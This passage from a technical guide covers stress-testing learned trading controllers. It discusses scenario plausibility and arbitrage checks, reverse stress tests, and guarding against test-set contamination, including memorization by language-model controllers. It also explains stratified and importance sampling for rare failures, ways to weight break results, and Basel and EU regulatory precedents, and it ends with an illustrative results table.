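Whatever its source, a scenario should go through the same four checks before it enters the test.

1. Distance from the estimated parameters. If θ is the list of scenario parameters and θ̂ the list of estimates, a standard measure is

   d² = (θ − θ̂)ᵀ C⁻¹ (θ − θ̂),

   where C is the covariance matrix of past changes in the parameters. Using the sampling error of the estimates for C is a serious mistake. Ten years of daily returns determine a constant volatility to within about 1.4% of its value, so a rise from 20% to 25% would be 18 standard errors away. Markets make moves of that size all the time.

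2. Economic consistency. The tester should write down a cause for the break and change everything that the cause would affect. If bond yields rise, for example, bond prices have to fall. In FORESIGHT-9, each scenario sets joint endpoints for all the markets, but the daily noise doesn't follow measured correlations. The S&P 500 and the Nasdaq 100 therefore need not move together from day to day as they do in reality, which could make a portfolio of both look safer than it is.

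3. Absence of arbitrage, or riskless profit. Suppose call options with the same expiry and strikes of 95, 100 and 105 cost 8.00, 5.50 and 2.50. Buying the first and third and selling two of the second brings in 0.50 immediately, and the position can never lose money at expiry. A controller that keeps learning during the test could make a fortune from such prices.

4. A tolerable oracle result. If a policy that knows the new parameters still loses more than the firm can afford, the scenario is useful for setting position limits but says little about whether a controller adapts well. An oracle that makes an enormous profit is also a warning, usually of arbitrage or some other flaw in the simulator.

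### Reverse stress testing

A reverse stress test starts from a loss L, such as one that would force the firm to close the book, and searches for the most plausible scenario that would cause it, whereas an ordinary stress test calculates the loss from a given scenario. Formally, the reverse test minimizes the distance d over all scenarios whose loss is at least L.

The earlier book is long one share and short an equal amount of another. Each share has a volatility of 20% and their correlation is 0.90, so the book's volatility is 8.9%. What is the most plausible way for the book's volatility to reach 20%?

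Suppose that a typical past change either raised volatility from 20% to 27% or lowered the correlation from 0.90 to 0.825, and that the two kinds of change were unrelated. The distances in the table are in multiples of these changes, measured after converting volatility to its logarithm and the correlation ρ to ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)).

| Cause | Volatility of each share | Correlation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
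| Correlation alone | 20% | 0.50 | 3.1 |
| Volatility alone | 45% | 0.90 | 2.7 |
| Both together | 31% | 0.79 | 2.0 |

The most plausible cause is a moderate change in both volatility and correlation. Changing one parameter at a time might have made this loss seem too unlikely to worry about. But which cause is most plausible depends on the history behind C. If volatility and correlation usually rise together, a rise in one and a fall in the other is less plausible than it appears in the table.

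A learned controller's loss has no formula, so the tester has to run the controller on many simulated paths for each candidate scenario. Starting the search from several sets of parameters helps, because a neural network can fail in small, isolated regions that a search starting only from the estimated parameters would miss.

The tester should then rerun the chosen scenario on new random seeds, because the search tends to select scenarios whose estimates are too high by chance. If the search tries 1,000 scenarios, the largest overestimate from noise will be about three standard errors.

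### When plausibility filters remove real breaks

Screening scenarios for plausibility can exclude the breaks that ruin firms, because these often looked implausible beforehand. From 2011, the Swiss National Bank kept the euro from falling below 1.20 francs. On January 15, 2015, it stopped, and the euro fell by more than 10% against the franc within the day. A screen based on distance from the data of the preceding quiet years would have excluded a move that large.

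In April 2020, a US oil futures contract closed at about −$38 a barrel, a price that would have failed any consistency check requiring positive prices. In the London Whale case, the historical data barely showed the factor that mattered most in the break.

But removing the filters altogether would make the test useless. A market that falls whenever the controller buys and rises whenever it sells will ruin any controller that trades, so the tester learns nothing from a failure there. The tester needs a way to exclude that market while keeping extreme but plausible cases like the Swiss franc.

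The best approach is to reject only impossible scenarios, such as those with an invalid correlation matrix or three mutually inconsistent exchange rates, and to label the rest. If a scenario's parameters are far from the estimated ones, the tester should still run it and report it in a separate group, possibly with a different weight in the overall evaluation.

This works well for distance but less well for economic consistency, because the break may overturn the tester's idea of what is consistent. Writing down a cause for the scenario helps. In 2014, a tester could easily have written "the central bank abandons its floor", even though nothing in recent prices pointed to it.

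Deciding how much arbitrage a scenario may contain also takes some judgment. In March 2020, some bond funds traded several percent below the reported value of their holdings. A scenario can include gaps like that if it also limits how much anyone can trade at those prices.

### Checking that a break is unseen

To claim that a scenario was unseen, the tester needs a record of the data used to develop the controller. The record should cover every parameter value drawn in training, which values occurred together, and how they changed within a path. It must also include fine-tuning, validation and any runs the developers used to choose settings. For example, Xia and colleagues did not train their controllers on March 2020, but their validation data included it.

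New parameter values for a kind of break seen in training are a weak test, and holding out a whole family of breaks is a stronger one. The developers might train on regime-transition shifts and correlation breaks, then test on volatility-of-volatility breaks. Holding out each family in turn takes three training runs instead of one, but it shows whether training on two families helps with the third.

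But the families can overlap. A simulator that often switches between calm and stressed regimes also makes volatility more erratic, so training on it may prepare a controller for a higher ξ even if ξ stays fixed. Comparing the size of daily volatility changes in the training and test paths would reveal this overlap.

The final scenarios also must not be used for tuning. If developers compare 20 equally good controllers on the final set and keep the best, its score will be about 1.9 standard errors too high on average. New random seeds would remove that bias, but developers who change the controller after each look at the results gradually fit it to those scenarios. It is safer for someone outside the development team to fix the final set in advance and run it once. Public scenarios don't stay unseen for long. Luo and colleagues have released all nine of their futures, so anyone can now train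 on them.

### Controller C

Moret and Lillo's third market maker, controller C, shows how easily a test set becomes a training set. Their controller B had earned less in two tests than in its training market. The first test had random regime lengths, and the second added buying or selling pressure that tended to keep its direction. Moret and Lillo then fine-tuned B to produce C.

The fine-tuning used a pool of 256 scenarios, half from each of the two models used for those tests. Over 2,000 episodes, it sampled scenarios more often if the controller had done badly in them, and it regularly replaced the easiest 10% with new draws from the same models. A penalty kept C's weights close to B's.

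C was tested on the same two scenario models used to fine-tune it. Its average profit was about 14% higher than B's with random regime lengths and about 17% higher when direction also persisted, and its profits varied about a quarter less across episodes. C hadn't simply memorized the scenarios, because the test used new random draws and episodes 100 times as long as those in fine-tuning. The gains show that the fine-tuning worked for those two kinds of market, but they aren't evidence of robustness to unseen breaks.

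C also earned 9.4% and 7.0% more than a version fine-tuned on scenarios chosen at random from the same two models. Random practice therefore raised B's profit by roughly 4% and 9%, and the focus on difficult scenarios provided the rest of C's gain. This split is approximate because Moret and Lillo used a single fine-tuning seed.

A fairer test would fine-tune on random regime lengths alone, test on persistent direction, and then do the reverse. A harder test would use a break that neither model contains, such as orders arriving in bursts, or a market where 90% of orders are buys when training never went above 80%.

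### Controllers built on language models

The record of training data is never complete for a controller built on a large language model. The language model may have been trained on thousands of articles about the 2008 crisis or the crash of March 2020 and how those events ended. Holding those years out of the price data doesn't remove what the model has already learned from text.

Even with the dates and names hidden, a language model might recognize a historical period from as little as two numbers, such as the S&P 500's 12% fall and the VIX's close near 83 on March 16, 2020. A tester can check for this by removing the labels, rescaling the prices and asking the model which period it is looking at. If it guesses much better than chance, the replay isn't a fair test.

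Another check for memorization is to change how a historical episode ends. The tester replays the market's fall in March 2020 but lets the fall continue in half of the runs after March 23, when the real market began to recover. A controller that buys heavily on that date in both versions, with no sign of a recovery in its data, may be relying on memory.

The outcomes of simulated futures can't be in a model's training data, which is probably the strongest argument for a design like FORESIGHT-9. Its futures begin in July 2026, and the controllers receive only market data up to the current simulated date. In the historical replay, however, both language models may have been trained on text about 2020 and the years that followed. Recall of those events could have affected the historical ranking, but Luo and colleagues say they can't identify it as a cause from their experiment.

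A live controller may use general knowledge of crises, such as the fact that central banks often cut rates in a panic, just as a human trader does, so there is no reason to remove that knowledge from the test. But it can make a simulated crisis easier than a real one. Luo and colleagues used a team of AI agents to write their scenarios, so the controllers may have learned the same ideas as those agents about how a crisis usually unfolds.

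The supplier of the language model may also replace it with a newer version trained on more recent material, which gives the tester a new controller. Any historical period that was safe to use because it came after the old model's training data then needs checking again, as does any scenario published in the meantime.

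## How many break runs to include and how to weight them

How many runs to include for each break and how much weight to give it in the final judgment are separate decisions. If the simulator produces breaks only as often as real markets do, the test will usually contain too few break runs to learn from, and their results will barely affect the average.

### How an average hides a break

In Mueller and colleagues' volatility experiment, refresh training beat static training by only 0.04% of the starting share price in a simulator with rare shifts. It did better by 1.48% in the break that most favored it and worse by 0.51% in the break that least favored it.

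Putting 4% of the weight on the largest gap and the other 96% on the static simulator, where the refresh-trained hedger was 0.02 worse, is enough to reproduce that average of 0.04. This is only an illustration, since the real average covers shifts of every size and the risk measure is not a simple mean.

Which hedger gets the better weighted score depends on what the tester counts as an ordinary market. If it is the static simulator, the refresh-trained hedger wins once the largest break has a weight above 1.3%. If it is the pair of volatilities behind the −0.51, the break needs a weight above 26%. The differences between the hedgers' losses at the two extremes nearly cancel in proportional terms, but not in absolute terms. The static-trained hedger's loss was 9.9% higher at one extreme, and the refresh-trained hedger's was 9.4% higher at the other. Absolute losses seem the better guide because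 they are what the firm has to pay.

Mueller and colleagues selected the two extremes because they had the largest gaps, so neither describes a typical break. These cases show how far individual results can be from the average, but they aren't a sound basis for a firm to estimate what either hedger will cost.

The same problem arises with a trading account. Suppose controller A returns 8% in an ordinary year and −60% in a year with a break, while controller B returns 7% and −15%. With a 1% chance of a break each year, their mean returns are

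A: 0.99 × 8% − 0.01 × 60% = 7.32%

B: 0.99 × 7% − 0.01 × 15% = 6.78%.

A has the higher mean if the break probability is below 1/46, or about 2.2%, and B does if it is above that. Nobody knows break probabilities that precisely. One break in 50 years of data is consistent, at 95% confidence, with an annual probability from 0.05% to 10.6%.

The mean also overstates A's value to an investor who reinvests profits, because an account that has lost 60% needs a gain of 150% to recover. If the tester compares compound growth rates instead, B is ahead when the break probability exceeds about 1.2%.

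The break probability must also match the episode length. At the earlier rate of 0.0002 a day, a break occurs in 4.9% of one-year episodes but only 1.3% of 64-day hedges. Applying the one-year figure to the hedges would give breaks nearly four times the correct weight.

### How many runs each break needs

If 1% of episodes contain a break, the probability that 100 episodes contain none is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Even 1,000 episodes contain about ten breaks, which is too few to measure a failure rate. The firm defines failure in advance, for example as a drawdown above 25%.

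Suppose the firm wants to be 95% confident that the controller fails in fewer than 1% of runs with a particular break. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of n runs without a failure would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 299, so about 300 break runs without a failure are enough. If the simulator produces the break naturally in about one of every 100 episodes, it would need about 30,000 episodes to produce that many.

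Requiring a perfect record also rejects many good controllers. The tester can allow some failures in exchange for more runs, with the same 95% confidence:

| Failures allowed | Break runs needed | Chance of passing if the true failure rate is 0.1% | Chance of passing if it is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 32% |
| 3 | 773 | 99% | 46% |

The tester has to choose a row before starting. Extending a planned 299 runs to 473 after seeing one failure gives the controller a second chance, so the confidence is no longer 95%. Stopping early once the controller has exceeded the allowed number of failures is harmless and saves a lot of computing on breaks that the controller handles badly.

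These numbers apply to each break separately. Suppose a tester runs each of 12 breaks 25 times and sees no failures. The 300 runs together suggest a low average failure rate, but the 25 runs for any one break only rule out a failure rate above about 11% for that break.

With 300 break runs, the expected shortfall in the worst 5% is the average loss over 15 runs. The standard error of that estimate is about 7% of its value if losses are normally distributed, and larger if extreme losses are more common than a normal distribution implies. Comparing two controllers can take fewer runs if they share random seeds. In the earlier example, 500 runs with shared seeds would measure the average difference in loss with a standard error of 0.1, whereas separate seeds would require 5,000.

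### Stratified sampling

Stratified sampling means running a chosen number of episodes with and without a break, then combining the results using whatever break probability the tester considers realistic. If f₀ is the failure rate without a break, f₁ the rate with one and π the probability that an episode contains a break, the overall failure rate is

(1 − π) f₀ + π f₁.

Suppose the controller fails in 0.1% of episodes without a break and 20% of those with one. If π, the probability that an episode contains a break, is 0.5%, the overall failure rate is 0.2%. If π is 5%, it is 1.1%. The tester can try any value of π without running the simulator again. Reporting both failure rates lets readers who disagree about π calculate the overall rate themselves.

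A sensible rule, published by the statistician Jerzy Neyman in 1934, is to make the number of runs in each group proportional to the group's weight times the standard deviation of its outcomes. For 10,000 episodes, this gives about 600 break runs if π is 0.5% and 4,000 if it is 5%. In the 5% case, the overall failure rate has a standard error of 0.05 percentage points, compared with 0.10 points for 10,000 naturally sampled episodes. Natural sampling would therefore need about four times as many episodes to reach the same precision.

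But the uncertainty about π is much larger than either of these errors. Moving π from 0.5% to 5% changes the overall failure rate by 0.9 percentage points, and adding runs does not reduce that uncertainty. Once there are enough break runs to judge each break separately, showing results for several values of π is more useful than adding episodes.

Averaging the ordinary and break results by frequency works for failure rates and average losses but not for expected shortfall. Suppose ordinary losses are normally distributed around zero with an expected shortfall of 10 in the worst 5%, every break run loses 60, and the probability of a break, π, is 1%. Averaging the two expected shortfalls by frequency gives 10.5. The correct figure is about 20, because break runs make up a fifth of the worst 5% of outcomes. To calculate it, the tester gives each ordinary run a weight of (1 − π)/n₀ and each break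 run a weight of π/n₁, where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of ordinary and break runs. The tester then sorts all the losses together and takes the weighted average of the worst ones, up to a total weight of 5%.

A plain average over a grid of test runs sets the weights implicitly. If the grid pairs four old volatilities with the same four new ones, 12 of the 16 pairs contain a break, so breaks get 75% of the weight. The average also counts a change in volatility from 10% to 40% as much as one from 10% to 20%.

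### Importance sampling

Stratified sampling separates runs with a break from runs without one. Importance sampling can go further and concentrate on the kinds of break, or sequences of price moves, that are most likely to cause a failure. The tester samples from a distribution q that makes these more common, then corrects for it. If p(x) is the probability density of scenario x in the assumed market, the estimated failure probability is

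(1/N) × the sum of p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ) over the runs that fail,

where N is the total number of runs. The ratio p/q is the importance weight. The estimate is correct on average as long as q can produce every failure that p can.

Suppose the simulator has a daily break probability of 0.0002, and the tester raises it to 0.002. The share of 250-day runs with a break rises from 5% to 39%. If each run has at most one break, a run in which it comes on day 100 has a weight of

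(0.0002/0.002) × (0.9998/0.998)⁹⁹ = 0.12,

so it counts for about an eighth of a normal run. A run with no break has a weight of 1.57.

Those weights cause no trouble because the tester changed only the timing of a single event. If the tester instead lowers every day's return by a small amount to make losses more common, the weight of a run is the product of 250 daily ratios, and a few runs can end up dominating the estimate. A standard diagnostic is the effective sample size,

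(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

Suppose returns are normally distributed and the tester is estimating an average over the whole market. If the tester lowers each day's return by 0.1 standard deviations, 10,000 runs give only as much information as about 820. If the tester lowers it by 0.2, they give less information than a single run. An estimate of a failure probability depends mostly on the weights of the failing runs, so the tester should also calculate the effective sample size for those runs.

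Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, deal with the same problem in language models, where small differences at each word accumulate over a long text. They use effective sample size to adjust their sampling distribution during training. They also warn about under-coverage, which happens when q rarely produces some failures that are fairly common under p. A sample that contains none of those failures can have well-behaved weights and still give an estimate far too low.

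In their tests, importance sampling was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain simulation, even counting training, for one family of events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion. But with 128 samples per estimate on the smaller of their two models, the 95th-percentile error for events rarer than one in ten million averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. That is accurate enough to tell a negligible risk from a serious one, but not to set a precise limit.

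Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, studied a simulated humanoid that fell about once in 110,000 episodes after 300,000 episodes of training. They used earlier, weaker versions of the same controller, which fell more often, to learn where to look for its failures. This cut the number of episodes needed to find a failure by a factor of 3,100. A trading firm could use saved versions from training in the same way, provided that they fail for reasons similar to the final controller's.

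Uesato and colleagues also derived how often to sample each starting condition when that condition only partly determines the outcome. The best sampling frequency is proportional to the condition's natural probability times the square root of its failure probability. If a controller fails after 1% of mild breaks and 25% of severe ones, the ratio of severe to mild breaks in the test should be five times the ratio in the assumed market.

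Uesato and colleagues varied only the starting conditions, whereas two later papers changed what happens at each step of an episode. In a small grid world with a failure rate of about 0.4%, the method in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) needed 552 episodes, compared with 19,306 for plain simulation. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) combined several sampling distributions, because a single one may find only one type of failure.

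*Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) notes that estimates become less stable when there are several separate regions of failure. For a trading controller, these regions might be a jump in volatility and a fall in correlation. If each accounts for half of all failures and the search finds only one, the estimated failure probability will be half the true value, and the reported error may still be small.

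A simple protection is to draw part of the sample from the original market, which Corso and colleagues call defensive importance sampling. If the tester chooses the market once per run and picks the original 20% of the time, the weight p/q can't exceed 5, where q is the combined distribution. If the simulator chooses again every day, the daily limits multiply, and the largest possible weight after ten days is nearly ten million. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) tests a robot that fails about once in 2,800 simulated runs. The test also samples from a mixture that keeps every scenario possible, and its weights also multiply across the steps of a run.

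*Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) considers using a fast approximation of a slow simulator to decide where to sample, which could help when a controller retrains during each test run. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator whose error bounds hold for a finite number of runs.

The tester still needs to know p, the probability of a break. Stratified sampling requires only this one uncertain number, and the tester can choose it later. Importance sampling over break sizes and types requires a whole probability distribution for them. If that distribution is wrong, a precise estimate can be worse than a rough range because it looks more reliable than it is.

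Stratified sampling is therefore enough for most break tests. If a controller fails in 20% of runs with a certain break, 400 ordinary runs with that break measure the failure rate with a relative error of 10%, according to a formula in Corso and colleagues. Importance sampling is worthwhile when failures are rare even after a break and the firm already has a distribution of breaks it is willing to defend.

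### Three ways to weight the results

The tester can weight each break by its estimated frequency, set a separate pass limit for each break, or judge the controller by its worst result. To see how much the choice matters, add a very cautious controller, C, to the earlier example:

| | Ordinary year | Break year | Mean with a 1% break probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8% | −60% | 7.32% |
| B | 7% | −15% | 6.78% |
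| C | 2% | −10% | 1.88% |

A tester who weights results by frequency and assumes a 1% break probability would choose A. One who excludes any controller that loses more than 20% in a break year, then picks the one with the highest ordinary return from the rest, would choose B. One who looks only at the worst year would choose C.

Weighting by frequency is the simplest to justify. Most years will have no break, and an evaluation that ignores this can reject a good controller because of an event that may never happen. When the probability of a break is low, this weighting also gives up no return in ordinary markets, because it favors A, which earns the full 8%. However, the choice between A and B depends on whether the probability of a break is above or below 2.2% a year, which can't be determined from the data. A high mean return also does little to help a firm that closes after losing 60%,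 because it can't earn the later 8% returns.

Pass limits avoid both difficulties. The firm can derive a limit from its capital without estimating how often the break occurs, and a controller that exceeds the limit fails however well it does in ordinary years. In this example, the limit lowers the return by one percentage point in every ordinary year and reduces the loss in a break year by 45 points, so it raises the average return if breaks come more often than once in 46 years.

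The limits can be arbitrary, though. Under a 20% loss limit, a controller that loses 19.9% passes and one that loses 20.1% fails, while a loss of 5% earns no more credit than one of 19%. Applying many limits together also makes it more likely that a safe controller is rejected. If a controller has a true failure rate of 0.1% under each of 12 breaks and must complete 299 runs of each without a failure, it has only a 3% chance of passing all 12. With 773 runs of each break and up to three failures allowed per break, the chance is 91%. Using 12 tests doesn't require the tester to raise the 95% confidence level, since an unsafe controller still has to pass the break that it handles badly.

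Judging by the worst case requires no probabilities, and it prevents a bad result from being hidden in an average. It suits a firm that could not survive the worst scenario and has good reason to believe it could happen. However, it can greatly reduce returns in ordinary markets. C earns 5 points less than B in every ordinary year and does 5 points better in a break year, so C is better on average only if breaks occur in more than half of all years.

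The worst-case result also depends heavily on which scenarios the tester includes. A scenario that ruins every controller makes them all look equally bad. To avoid this, the tester can compare each result with the best available in the same market. A's largest shortfall is then 50 points, B's is 5 and C's is 6, so the tester would choose B. In an actual break test, the tester can use the oracle benchmark for this comparison.

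Combining the rules works better than relying on any one of them. The tester can apply pass limits to the breaks that the firm must survive, rank the controllers that pass by their average over a range of break probabilities, and report the worst case without basing the choice on it. In the example, a 20% limit on losses excludes A. B then has a higher mean than C at every break probability below 50%, so the tester can choose B without knowing the exact probability, provided it is below 50%.

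### Precedents in bank and trading regulation

Bank regulators have already had to decide how much weight to give rare stress. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach* describes how banks may calculate the capital they need against trading losses. It uses expected shortfall at the 97.5% level, the average of the worst 2.5% of outcomes.

Under the Basel rule, a bank bases its stressed figure on the 12 months that would have been worst for its current portfolio, chosen from a period that must go back at least to 2007. It weights the observations in those months equally. That year would make up only 5% of the observations in 20 years of data, but the stressed figure depends on it alone, however rare such years are.

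Some of today's instruments have no price history going back to 2007. The bank therefore calculates the stressed figure from a smaller set of risk factors (market variables such as interest rates and share prices) with long histories, then scales it up:

stressed expected shortfall, smaller set × (current expected shortfall, full set / current expected shortfall, smaller set).

The ratio in brackets can't be less than 1. If the smaller set gives 40 in the stress year and 10 today, and the full set gives 12 today, the result is 40 × 12/10 = 48.

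Under the Basel rules, a bank that has too little data to model a risk factor must use a stress scenario at least as cautious as the calibration it uses for modelled risks. If the supervisor doesn't accept the scenario, the bank must assume the maximum possible loss. Basel therefore uses a worst case only when the evidence is inadequate, which seems a sensible model for breaks whose size nobody can estimate.

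A tester can borrow Basel's idea of choosing the stress period separately for each portfolio. The break that hurts controller A most may not be the one that hurts B most, so the tester should search for each controller's worst break and search again after retraining. But Basel's method applies market moves to the positions held today, whereas a controller changes its positions as the market moves. Its stress year also comes from history, so it can't contain a new kind of break.

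The European Union's rules for trading algorithms are closer to pass limits. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires investment firms to test every year whether their algorithmic trading systems can withstand increased order flow or market stress. Firms design the tests, which must include twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. Firms must also use a test environment separate from live trading and make sure their algorithms keep working effectively in stressed markets.

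The two required tests measure capacity. A controller could process twice the usual number of messages without an error and still lose 60% of its account when correlations change. The broader duty to withstand market stress could include break tests, but the regulation doesn't specify which breaks to test or how large a loss is acceptable.

It also requires firms to test their safeguards, including the ability to cancel all open orders immediately. A tester should therefore run each break with the safeguards on and again with them off. If a controller passes only because a loss limit stops it in every run, the limit protects the firm from that break, but the controller hasn't adapted to it.

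In February 2026, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, clarified its expectations in a supervisory briefing that covers testing and touches on artificial intelligence, according to its announcement (ESMA, 2026). The law firm Macfarlanes explains that the briefing is not binding, but that ESMA expects firms to consider AI's influence on their algorithms in their annual self-assessments. According to *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, a summary by the law firm CMS, firms must test again after any change that may alter an algorithm's behavior or risk. On that reading, a controller that updates its weights weekly might need a new test every week. A firm could try to avoid this by testing the update rule, though it isn't clear that a supervisor would accept that.

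### A sample results table

The table below uses invented figures to show how a tester might report one controller's results. Each run lasts one year, and a run fails if its drawdown exceeds 25%. The controller passes if the upper bound on its failure rate, which is the highest rate consistent with the results at 95% confidence, is below 1%.

| Test | Assumed chance per year | Runs | Failures | Failure rate (upper bound) | Expected shortfall, worst 5% (oracle) | Result |
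|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 90–97.5% | 10,000 | 10 | 0.10% (0.17%) | 9% (8%) | Pass |
| Stressed spells last five times as long | 1–4% | 773 | 1 | 0.13% (0.61%) | 14% (12%) | Pass |
| Correlation falls from 0.9 to 0.5 | 1–3% | 773 | 3 | 0.39% (1.00%) | 17% (12%) | Pass, narrowly |
| Volatility of volatility doubles | 0.5–3% | 773 | 31 | 4.0% (5.4%) | 24% (13%) | Fail |
| All three breaks at once | Unknown | 773 | 155 | 20% (23%) | 38% (21%) | Reported without a limit |

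The controller's overall failure rate, weighted by the assumed frequencies and leaving out the last row, is between 0.12% and 0.23% a year. If all three breaks happened together in 1% of years, the higher figure would rise to 0.43%. A firm whose only limit was 1% on the overall rate would therefore have approved this controller, although it fails in about one in 25 of the years when the volatility of volatility doubles.
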